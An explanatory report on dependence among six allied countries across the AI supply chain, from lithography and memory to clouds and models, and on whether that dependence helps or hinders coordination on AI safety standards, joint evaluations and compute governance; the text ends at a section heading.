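# Dependence among allies in the AI supply chain and its effect on AI safety coordination

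## What is the AI stack, and what would allies have to coordinate to make AI safer?

The AI stack is the set of layers that go into building and running advanced AI: chipmaking tools and materials, memory, chip fabrication and packaging, chip design, cloud data centres, and models. No country has all of them. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, many of the materials and other tools from Japan, much of the specialised memory from South Korea, and most of the processors from Taiwan. American companies design the chips, own the largest clouds and train most of the leading models outside China. The United Kingdom makes little of the hardware, but its government runs one of the leading institutes for testing models.

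These six are allies or close partners, and they share a concern about where AI is going. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists misuse, loss of control and cyber-attacks among the risks that may outpace the government's ability to understand and limit them. AI safety here means making such harms less likely. Whether the six can work together on it depends partly on what physically happens at each step of the stack and who could stop it.

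### From design file to running model

Engineers at a design company first lay out an AI chip's billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, because nobody could draw the circuits by hand. Specialist firms then turn the layout into photomasks, stencil-like plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

The masks go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The foundry coats a silicon disc (the wafer) with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating. Etching machines cut along the pattern, other machines add new material, and the foundry repeats the cycle dozens of times. The older generation of lithography machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newer uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest features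 and makes the most advanced chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts EUV machines, the best DUV machines, photomasks, photoresists and design software among the chain's chokepoints, which are steps with few suppliers, high barriers to entry and no ready substitute.

The foundry makes the logic die, the part of the chip that calculates. The die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so chipmakers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory chips, next to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM rose from about half of what four leading American designers spent on chip components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

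Packaging joins the logic die to the memory. In today's leading chips, the die and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI puts fabrication of the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before, with the memory already available by then. Because the steps have to happen in order, a shortage at one holds up the rest. The worst shortage was in packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and in memory after that.

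The finished chip goes into a server, which is housed in a data centre with networking, cooling and a very large power supply. A developer trains a model there by using the chips to process an enormous amount of text and other data, while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists large datasets, specialised labour, electricity and cloud access among the other requirements, and points out that the developer pays before anyone knows what the model will be worth. After training, data centres run the model for users, who may be anywhere with an internet connection.

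Controlling access to chips differs from controlling access to trained models, because chips must be manufactured and shipped, while a model is a file. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer within hours, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. The Commons committee is particularly concerned about models with published weights because Chinese developers release many of them.

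CSET judges that reproducing the whole chip supply chain at home would be incredibly difficult and costly for any country, including the United States.

### Three kinds of agreement

"Coordinating on AI safety" can refer to at least three kinds of agreement, each of which would require quite different things of a government.

Joint safety standards are common written rules for how developers must build, test or release advanced models. In Seoul in 2026, an international network of government testing bodies completed the nearest existing example, its first best-practice document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises it. The document gives guidance only on measurement, covering how an outside evaluator should define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable,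 and draw out the most a model can do. It does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be before a developer has to hold it back. That would be harder to agree, since the Commons committee found that Britain lacks definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds even for itself. The network's membership is also a problem, because it includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan. The Netherlands has no seat of its own, though the European Union does.

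A binding standard would require each government to write the same rule into its law or public contracts, enforce it against its own companies, and not loosen it alone when a competitor pulls ahead.

Shared evaluations are tests that governments run together, or whose results they agree to exchange and rely on. In 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement to test advanced models jointly and share research, model access and staff, according to AISI. The obligation falls mainly on the developer's home government, which has to let its companies show unreleased products to foreign officials and has to pass on bad results about a national champion. The partner has to protect trade secrets and dangerous findings. The institutes themselves haven't settled how much to share. Canada's institute has argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for material such as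 test questions about biological weapons.

Compute governance means rules that use control over AI chips and data centres to monitor or limit what AI is built and by whom. For example, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging firms that handle advanced chips. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the regulations now in force, an advanced logic chip exported by a foundry or packager is presumed to be a restricted data-centre part unless the company shows otherwise, and many of these companies are not American.

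That rule is an American measure, not an agreement among allies. A joint version would require each government to make its own chipmakers, packagers or cloud companies check their customers, report some of them and turn some away, which would lose them sales. The rule's main purpose is also national security, which only partly overlaps with safety. BIS has justified chip controls by citing the danger that large models will make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it has also cited China's military modernisation, which is a different concern.

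### Who tests the models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. Britain later renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, connects these changes with a turn towards national security.

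The institutes' most valuable work is pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model before its developer releases it, while there is still time to fix a fault or delay the launch. They mostly need the developer's consent to do this. The American institute first got access through separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* reported. In October 2025 both companies described their work with the American and British institutes, and *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's note by Whittaker, called these collaborations voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI, the British institute, has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill.

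Parliament could partly change this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the government had proposed a clause giving it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Enforcing such a clause would be harder than passing it, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. A British official with a legal right to test a model in California would still need someone there to hand it over.

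The institutes also answer to their own governments. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would use the international network to promote sound measurement and advocate for US interests. There is nothing wrong with that, but it means the network is not a purely scientific body.

### Licences, American parts and American tools

Governments already have strong legal powers over chips and chipmaking machines. The basic one is the export licence, a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer or country. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes the American procedure. A company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the President. For destinations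 under an American arms embargo, including China, officials review many chip-related applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless the applicant makes a strong enough case.

Other countries also license exports, but the American system is unusual in how far it extends to goods that never enter the United States. It reaches these goods in two ways.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the de minimis rule, under which a foreign product ordinarily comes under US law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, the threshold is 10%. Before March 1987, any amount of American content was enough, according to BIS (2008).

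Suppose a European company sells a chipmaking machine for $10 million, and $2 million of that is controlled American parts. The American share is

$$\frac{2}{10} = 20\%.$$

Under the ordinary rule, US law covers a sale to Iran but not a sale to China. BIS counts a part toward the threshold only if the machine needs it to function, the seller customarily includes it, and it travels with the machine. For certain advanced chipmaking tools, however, BIS has removed the threshold. If the European machine is on that list, is going to China and contains even one controlled American chip, US law applies regardless of the 20%.

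The company might then remove every American part and buy its control chip from a foundry in Taiwan. That would leave no American content to count under the de minimis rule, since BIS does not treat the technology behind a product as part of its content. But the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. For chipmaking equipment, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also covers listed machines that merely contain a chip from such a factory. The Taiwanese control chip very probably qualifies. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that, in a companion rule on sales to certain blacklisted companies, it presumes that any integrated circuit was made with at least one.

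The redesigned machine has no American parts but is still subject to US law when exported to China, though the seller does not always need an American licence. The 2024 rule exempts exporters in listed countries and in any other country that has adopted equivalent controls. In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes the exemptions as a reward for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that align their rules with American policy. Japan had put advanced DUV lithography machines on its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. An allied government that copies the American control keeps the decision over its own company's exports, which BIS may otherwise make.

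### Why the central question is open

Does all this dependence make it easier or harder for the six to agree on safety standards, shared evaluations and compute governance?

The argument that dependence makes it easier for allies to coordinate is straightforward. An export control by one country achieves little if buyers can get the same product from another, and the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) records Congress's long-held view that coordination makes controls both more effective and cheaper. No ally can run the AI stack alone, so each has a reason to keep the others cooperating. CSET concludes that if the United States and its democratic allies control who can make advanced chips, they can ensure that the technologies built on them are safe and ethical. This assumes that the allies want the same things from their control and can agree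 on who exercises it.

But a government can also withhold whatever it brings to a joint scheme. The United States has the models and much of the chip technology, while the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan still hold key chokepoints (CSIS, 2025). In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. In November, the Dutch trade minister responded to an American bill that could end the lithography company ASML's business in China by saying his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In December, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, saying that Britain could lose access to foreign technology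 if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

These episodes don't settle how dependence among allies affects coordination on AI safety. The British institute regained its access, the Dutch minister was objecting to a bill that had not become law, and Reynolds was predicting a loss that has not happened. Governments that can hurt one another may negotiate common rules, or the government with the least to lose may write the rules while the others look for substitutes. The episodes are equally compatible with both outcomes. Governments may also have real leverage but use it on trade and China policy, and never ask for anything on safety.

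## Who depends on whom, and how easily could each be replaced?

A government's place in the AI supply chain gives it power over other countries mainly when they would struggle for longer without that government than it would without them. Dependence between two countries is called asymmetric when each needs the other but one would lose more from a break or could bear it for less time. This asymmetry is hard to judge from market shares, because a monopolist can still depend on a handful of customers and a single source for a vital part, as the Dutch company ASML does.

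### Lithography

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It sold 48 of them in 2025, up from 44 in 2024 (ASML, *Financial performance*, 2025 annual report). They start at roughly $220 million each, according to *Technological Chokepoints*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026). ASML has one competitor, Nikon of Japan, in DUV immersion machines, the most advanced of the older generation.

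ASML currently can't build enough machines to meet demand. It plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV and DUV immersion machines by 30% in 2027 and had been considering another 30% in 2028, which together would raise capacity to 69% above the 2026 level (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML no longer expects its planned supply to be enough, and that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker that lost its place in the queue for EUV machines could not buy them from another supplier.

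ASML itself relies on outside suppliers for about 80% of its materials and parts, according to its *Strategic report*. The most important is the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, the sole supplier of its lenses and mirrors. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so ASML's EUV machines have to reflect it through a vacuum using mirrors with hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick. Zeiss's output limits how many machines ASML can make, and ASML writes that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss ended the relationship.

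Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, builds the light source with a laser from the German firm Trumpf. The laser hits tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, each one twice, and heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan counts more than 450,000 components in each laser. Dylan formerly led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute and interviewed former American and Dutch officials about ASML.

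ASML also uses American technology under licence. The US Department of Energy paid for EUV research until Congress cut the money in 1996, and Intel then set up a consortium to continue it. ASML and Zeiss started a European consortium, and the two consortia merged in 1999. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence from the Department of Energy to make EUV machines, and according to Dylan it still makes them under that licence. Two years after receiving it, ASML completed its purchase of Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, whose old site in Wilton, Connecticut, is now ASML's largest research base outside Europe. ASML's electron-beam tools for finding defects come from San Jose.

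ASML depends almost as heavily on its customers. Taiwan accounted for 25.5% of its sales in 2025, South Korea for 25.0%, and China for 29.1%, even though export controls keep EUV machines out of China. A single customer, which ASML doesn't name but which is presumably TSMC, accounted for 23.9%.

If the Dutch government stopped deliveries of ASML's lithography machines to Taiwan, ASML would lose about a quarter of its revenue, while TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has. ASML estimates that about 95% of the lithography machines it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. The halt would first disrupt TSMC's plans to expand. TSMC would suffer much sooner if ASML also withdrew its engineers, because some maintenance, such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, takes skills that people learn only on the job.

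### Materials and process tools

Japan's position comes from the many materials and tools it supplies for everyday use in chip factories, though no single one is as dominant as the EUV machine. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical are among the main makers of photoresist. Shin-Etsu and another Japanese company, Sumco, lead in silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron makes the equipment that coats wafers with resist and later develops the pattern. An older CSET brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, adds that American and Japanese companies dominate the tools for etching, process control and deposition (adding thin layers of material).

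Cutting off Japanese photoresist would hurt a chipmaker sooner than cutting off new lithography machines. A factory uses up resist continually and can't stockpile it for long because it deteriorates. American, German and Korean companies also make photoresists, but a chipmaker has to test a new one in its own process before trusting it with expensive wafers. A complete Japanese embargo would therefore probably hurt a leading factory within months.

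It would also hurt the Japanese suppliers, whose best customers are in Taiwan and South Korea. EconPol's *Global Semiconductor Value Chain* lists Japan with the United States, Germany and the Netherlands as a net exporter of chipmaking equipment, while South Korea, Taiwan and China are the main exporters of finished chips. Japan sells what others need to make advanced chips but has to import many of the chips. Its materials industry also has weak points, and the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Identifying choke points in the semiconductor supply chain* warns that it could be disrupted without better preparation.

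Even if the six pooled their resources, they would still need outside suppliers. Chip factories use helium, much of it from Qatar. BISI's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in Europe's Semiconductor Industry Amid the Iran Conflict* describes how drone strikes disrupted that supply. AMRO, an economic research body for East and Southeast Asia, recommends that South Korea stockpile and recycle helium. China has placed export controls on some minerals the industry relies on.

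### Memory

Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to The Diplomat (2025). Nearly all the rest came from Micron, an American company.

Micron is a real alternative, but a small one. If all Korean supply stopped and Micron began with a tenth of the market, it would have to grow tenfold to fill the gap. At a growth rate of 50% a year, that would take

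$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.5} \approx 5.7 \text{ years}.$$

Micron has been gaining, however, and aimed to raise its share of high-bandwidth memory to match its share of ordinary memory, somewhat over a fifth. Starting from a fifth, it would need about four years. Both figures are optimistic, since Micron would need new factories and more machines from ASML, which already has a queue of orders.

SK Hynix and Samsung depend heavily on a few buyers. Both sell memory to Nvidia, and Samsung has qualified its newest memory for Google's own AI chips. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) reports that this secured Samsung more than three times its earlier supply volume for 2026. South Korea then has to buy back the finished processors. In October 2025, Nvidia promised the country 260,000 of them by 2030, for Samsung, Hyundai, SK and the internet company Naver. The Korean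 government and Korean companies also rent much of their computing from foreign clouds.

Analysts disagree about how permanent Korea's position is. Draudt-Véjares and Lee think its scale and links across several layers make it hard to replace in the near term. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* argues that an exporter without control of standards and platforms may end up "admired but ultimately substitutable". The calculations above favour the first view for the rest of this decade, but not necessarily beyond it.

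### Fabrication and packaging

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design AI processors and have relied on TSMC to make them. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging. Dependence on TSMC is probably the hardest in the AI supply chain to escape quickly. TSMC does not have a complete monopoly, as ASML does in EUV lithography, but a stoppage at TSMC would cut off most new AI chips within months.

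Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic chips. Samsung is working with Tesla on chips for self-driving cars and robots. But a designer can't send the same file to another foundry, because each one has its own manufacturing process. Engineers would have to adapt the layout, order new masks and test the result, and the second foundry would need spare capacity.

TSMC needs ASML's machines, Japanese materials and American design software, and it earns most of its revenue from American customers. Taiwan also imports nearly all its energy. *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) lists crises in the Strait of Hormuz and the Taiwan Strait among the threats to Taiwanese supply. Europe and Taiwan both depend on others for design software, and the paper proposes that they work towards independence.

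### Design, clouds and models

The United States is strongest in chip design. Its companies design most of the leading AI processors and lead in the software used worldwide to design chips. Even China, which has far more money and engineers to spend on replacing this software than any of the five allies besides the United States, holds only 3% of the market for design software and reusable circuit designs, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025).

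Britain remains dependent on American cloud providers even though nobody forces it to. Sim and colleagues estimate that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft take 70 to 80% of British cloud revenue. Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. Switching often means rewriting programs that rely on services only the current provider offers. Britain also has limited bargaining power because it accounts for only about 3% of global demand.

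Attempts to build substitutes have gone badly. UKCloud, a British-owned provider that served the public sector, collapsed, and Gaia-X, a European effort to build an alternative, had similar difficulties. Sim and colleagues report that the market share of European and other allied providers fell from about 26% in 2017 to 10%. The same large American companies also own many of the processors and some of the models. Marciniak points out that such a company can reserve scarce chips for itself and build its own model into software that customers already use.

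For routine work, models are easier to replace than clouds. A company can often switch to another model through a common software interface, or download an open model, whose weights the developer has published. Models are harder to replace than clouds when a government needs the very best one, for example to find security flaws before attackers do. It then has far fewer options, which is why the loss of access to American models in June 2026 worried allies. By 2025 the United States had produced 40 leading models, China 15 and Europe three, according to Sim and colleagues.

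The United States has Intel, Micron and several of the world's largest toolmakers, but its model developers would soon run short of new chips without Taiwan and South Korea. The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* recommends spreading production among foreign partners instead of rebuilding everything at home. That would make a single failure less dangerous, but it would leave the United States dependent on allies.

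### Britain's position

Arm, based in Cambridge, is the closest thing Britain has to a chokepoint in hardware. It licenses processor designs and an instruction set, the basic list of commands that software uses to control a chip. Nvidia, Amazon and Google all use Arm technology in the general-purpose processors that work alongside their AI chips. Companies could switch to Intel or AMD processors, or to RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use for free, but they would need years to redesign chips and adapt software. It isn't obvious that the British government could use this dependence, because the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm.

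Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has a similar problem. It does much of its research in London, but it belongs to an American company and uses that company's chips and data centres. Britain has little large-scale chip manufacturing to fall back on. Chatham House's *The balancing act for the UK’s semiconductor strategy* (2023) describes the government's 20-year strategy, which concentrates on design, research and some parts of next-generation manufacturing.

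The table compares these dependencies. The times in the last column are rough estimates that assume governments and companies would start looking for a replacement immediately.

| | What it supplies | What it cannot do without | Who could replace it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | All EUV machines and most DUV immersion machines | American light sources and licensed technology; German mirrors; customers in Taiwan and South Korea | Nobody for EUV for years; Nikon for some DUV machines now |
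| **Japan** | Photoresists, wafers, and coating, etching and deposition tools | Foreign chipmakers as customers; imported AI chips | American firms for some tools now; other chemical firms for photoresists after lengthy testing |
| **South Korea** | About 90% of high-bandwidth memory in 2025; some advanced fabrication | ASML's machines; Japanese materials; American customers and clouds | Micron for a small part now; four to six years or more for the rest |
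| **Taiwan** | Fabrication of most leading AI processors and much of their packaging | ASML's machines; Japanese materials; American software and customers; imported energy | Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants for a part; the 2030s for most of the rest |
| **United States** | Chip designs, design software, clouds, leading models, EUV light sources and process tools | Taiwanese fabrication; Korean memory; Dutch machines; Japanese materials | Open models at once for routine work; European clouds for selected uses; nobody soon for design software or the light source |
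| **United Kingdom** | Arm's processor designs; AI research; government testing of models | American clouds, AI chips and most leading models | Intel, AMD or RISC-V for Arm over several years; other institutes for some of the testing |

### What the allies are building

All of these governments want to be harder to cut off, and most are spending heavily on it. The announcements can easily mislead readers, because planned and working factories often appear in the same list.

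TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made there. At that point the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so the factory had moved only one step of the supply chain to the United States.

Larger claims about American capacity are mostly forecasts. Taipei Times (2025) cites a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate that planned investment would give the United States almost 30% of world capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032. Europe and Japan together would have about 12%, and China 2%. Even if companies build everything on schedule, that leaves about 56%, presumably almost all of it in Taiwan and South Korea. The category also includes chips several generations behind the best, and TSMC has so far introduced its most advanced chips first in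 Taiwan.

TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, is producing chips, though not the most advanced ones. Rapidus, which the Japanese government backs, is more ambitious. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports that the company has more than $5.4 billion in government pledges and aims for pilot production of 2-nanometre chips by 2027. Pilot production would test whether the process works. Rapidus would then have to make chips in large numbers with few defects and find customers willing to leave TSMC. It would also need EUV machines, so its success would reduce dependence on Taiwan but increase demand for ASML's machines.

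TSMC and three European partners are investing in a factory in Dresden that will make 22- and 28-nanometre chips. These are useful for cars and industrial equipment, but the technology is far too old for leading AI processors.

Replacing ASML would take a different kind of breakthrough. Canon has developed nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the wafer like a stamp instead of projecting it with light. It is hard to make a durable stamp with features that small. Other researchers are trying to draw patterns with many electron beams at once, or to use chemicals that arrange themselves into the right shapes. Dylan reports that analysts don't expect nanoimprint, the most often cited alternative, to replace EUV soon for making the most advanced chips.

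China has the strongest reason to build its own EUV machines, since it can't buy them. In its older brief, CSET judged it very likely that China would fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. That forecast now looks less secure. Sim and colleagues describe progress in advanced DUV tools, although they consider EUV much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. ASML took many years to get from a prototype to a machine that runs reliably in a factory. If China builds such a machine, the allies will lose much of their ability to set terms for chipmaking outside their own group, however well they cooperate.

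### Sovereign AI

The distinction between plans and working capacity also applies to sovereign AI, which is a country's ability to obtain and govern advanced AI without needing a foreign government's permission.

South Korea has gone further than most countries in trying to build its own AI models. In July 2025 it began a project to develop them by 2027, and it required entrants to design and train them from scratch. Naver, which had led the country's push for sovereign AI, was eliminated after it emerged that its model used an image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even a rich country with its own memory-chip industry has found it hard to avoid foreign components. South Korea may also struggle to power the data centres, because more than half of the national electricity company's planned grid projects are behind schedule, according to Draudt-Véjares and Lee.

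In 2025, the Dutch company ASML, Europe's strongest hardware company, invested €1.3 billion in France's Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, for a stake of about 11%. ASML invested mainly to use Mistral's models in lithography and engineering. The deal doesn't give Mistral a European source of AI chips.

Britain has one substantial public machine in operation, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which uses more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. The government has promised a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030. How much of this happens on time may depend on the electricity supply. According to a London Assembly report cited by Marciniak, data centres contributed to shortages of grid capacity in West London so severe that some housing developers were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

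A national data centre that already holds an open model gives a country some protection, because nobody abroad can switch the model off during a diplomatic dispute. But AI chips age quickly, and the owner still depends on Nvidia and TSMC for the next generation. Dylan describes this as exchanging dependence on access to models for dependence on hardware and maintenance. That may still be a good exchange for a government worried about a sudden cut-off, because a hardware embargo takes years to have its full effect.

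### Who could stop the chain?

Only the United States has a direct legal or commercial connection to every layer of the supply chain. In lithography, its connections are the light source and the Department of Energy licence. American companies make etching and deposition tools, and Micron makes memory. TSMC uses American design software to prepare chips for American customers, who put them in American clouds to train American models. The foreign direct product rule gives many of these connections legal force.

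The Netherlands controls a step that nobody else can perform, but it has much less choice about how to use that control. A general halt to EUV deliveries would do enormous damage to American plans, but it would also cut off ASML's income, and the United States could respond by withholding the light source. Dylan calls the result "mutually assured destruction at best". Taiwan and South Korea are in a similar position. If either stopped supplying American chip designers, it would sharply slow both AI development and the industry its own economy relies on.

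The United States couldn't stop the whole chain without cutting off its own supply either. If it denied TSMC design software, Nvidia would have no new chips to sell. But unlike the hardware suppliers, it can cut off a single ally with little loss of revenue and quickly reverse the decision. It could refuse Britain a new model, lose very little revenue because Britain is a small part of the market, and restore access a week later. The Dutch government could try to do the same by refusing machines only for factories in the United States, but American companies would still get most of their AI chips from Taiwan, where they are made on machines that ASML has already delivered.

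## How could dependence help or hinder a safety agreement in principle?

A government that can cut off an ally's supply with little harm to itself and restore it a week later is in a stronger position than one whose only threat would ruin its own largest company. Political scientists have studied such differences since the 1970s, mostly in disputes over oil, grain and money. Their work suggests several ways dependence could help the six reach a safety agreement, and at least as many ways it could hinder them.

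### Who would lose more

*Interdependence in World Politics* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), the opening chapter of a book first published in 1977, defines power as the ability to get others to do something they otherwise wouldn't, at an acceptable cost to oneself. It describes asymmetric dependence as a source of this power, because the less dependent side can threaten a change that would hurt the other side more.

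Keohane and Nye distinguish two measures of that loss. Sensitivity is what a country suffers before it has had time to change its policies, and vulnerability is what it still suffers after changing them. At the time, the United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore that aluminium comes from. Keohane and Nye argue that this didn't show the country was vulnerable, because nobody had worked out how much substitutes would cost or how long they would take to develop.

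In the AI supply chain, the two measures often give different results. If EUV deliveries stopped, chipmakers would suffer little at first, but no change of policy would get them new machines for years. A government that loses access to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is affected the same day, though it can soon switch to an open model for routine work. Threatening to withdraw a model may therefore be more useful in a dispute that has to end within a month.

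Even a clear advantage doesn't guarantee results, because "a lot is often lost in the translation" from resources to outcomes, as Keohane and Nye write. The weaker government may be more united, or care more about the issue and accept more harm. The stronger one may not fully control its own policy. In the grain trade of 1972 to 1975, the United States could have managed without Soviet customers more easily than the Soviet Union could have managed without American grain, but Washington could use this advantage only as long as groups that profited from the exports didn't control the policy. A government whose chip company earns a large share of its revenue abroad has the same problem.

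### Control of a hub

Keohane and Nye mostly compare pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at the shape of the whole network. It argues that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because new users join where others already are and large operators have lower costs. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) and collect information about what passes through it (the panopticon effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the general condition as one where a position in a network gives its holder a bargaining advantage.

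Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, which was easier because SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could easily have done this if the other had opposed it. But in 2018 SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions after the United States threatened sanctions, even though the European Union objected. The American pressure led European politicians to discuss building their own payment channels.

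A government can make little use of a hub without the right laws and agencies. The US government gathered a lot of intelligence through American internet companies, but it had no comparable way to make them cut off other countries, and it believed that an open internet served its interests. Similarly, a government that hosts an important chip company but can't demand its customer records won't learn much from its presence.

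### Power over the rules

The British political economist Susan Strange thought structural power mattered more than influence over a particular decision. *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, by Gwynn, quotes her description of structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". It comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. The United States has a good deal of control over all four in its dealings with the other five governments. It protects several of them militarily, and its companies design the chips, raise the money for data centres and know most about the leading models.

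Structural power can work without threats. If American developers decide how much of a model outsiders may examine, foreign institutes will design their tests around that limit, and stricter tests may never come up for discussion. Dylan applies Strange's idea to chips and concludes that American strength in design and American content throughout the supply chain give Washington "escalation dominance", meaning it can keep raising the stakes until the other side has to stop.

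Germain and Haggart, in *Strangely inspired*, think that scholars have neglected Strange's framework and should revive it in a modified form. But the framework is hard to disprove, which is a serious weakness in an explanation. Almost any outcome that suits the United States can pass as evidence of structural power.

### How dependence could help

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 2013) summarises the view among theorists of cooperation that issues such as trade and arms control have different strategic structures and therefore present different obstacles. The same is probably true of safety standards, shared evaluations and compute governance, so dependence might help with one of these and hinder another.

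The simplest advantage is that few parties have to agree. If each pair of governments has one disagreement to settle, six governments have 15 to settle and 30 governments have 435. Concentration also reduces the number of companies that a rule has to cover. A rule for advanced chips that bound the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States would cover nearly all the supply outside China, although a rule for models would still miss Chinese developers.

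Dependence could also make promises more believable. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) compares business partners to rulers who exchanged hostages to secure a treaty. A supplier that builds a plant for one customer will lose heavily if that customer leaves. If the customer makes an equally specialised investment in return, both have a reason to stay. TSMC and its American customers are in roughly this position, because the customers fit their designs to TSMC's process and TSMC builds capacity for them.

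Mutual dependence could support a safety agreement, since each government would keep its word partly because the others supply something it needs. But this works only if governments would withhold supplies after a breach and would not withhold them otherwise. No government would stop deliveries of lithography machines because a partner had skipped one joint evaluation. Mutual dependence is therefore better suited to preventing a complete break than to enforcing the details of a standard.

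Governments could also trade access for safety commitments. The United States might offer an ally chips or early use of a model if the ally secured its data centres and adopted common tests. A supplier could ask for similar commitments in return for priority delivery of its machines. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (2009) argues that an advantage in economic dependence doesn't by itself bring political influence. Both sides must also gain more from trading economic resources for a political concession than from bargaining over the economic gains alone. A supplier in a strong position could ask for a higher price instead, so it will ask for a safety rule only if it values the rule more than the money it gives up.

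Lastly, hubs could provide information to check compliance. Chipmakers know how many advanced processors they ship and to whom, and cloud companies know who rents large numbers of them. Governments could compare these records with what developers declare. The dominant coalition in EU politics quietly accepted American use of SWIFT payment data as long as the United States shared the results, which suggests that dependent allies may even welcome such monitoring if they benefit from it. Chip records show where someone could train a large model, but a government still needs access to the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

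### How dependence could hinder

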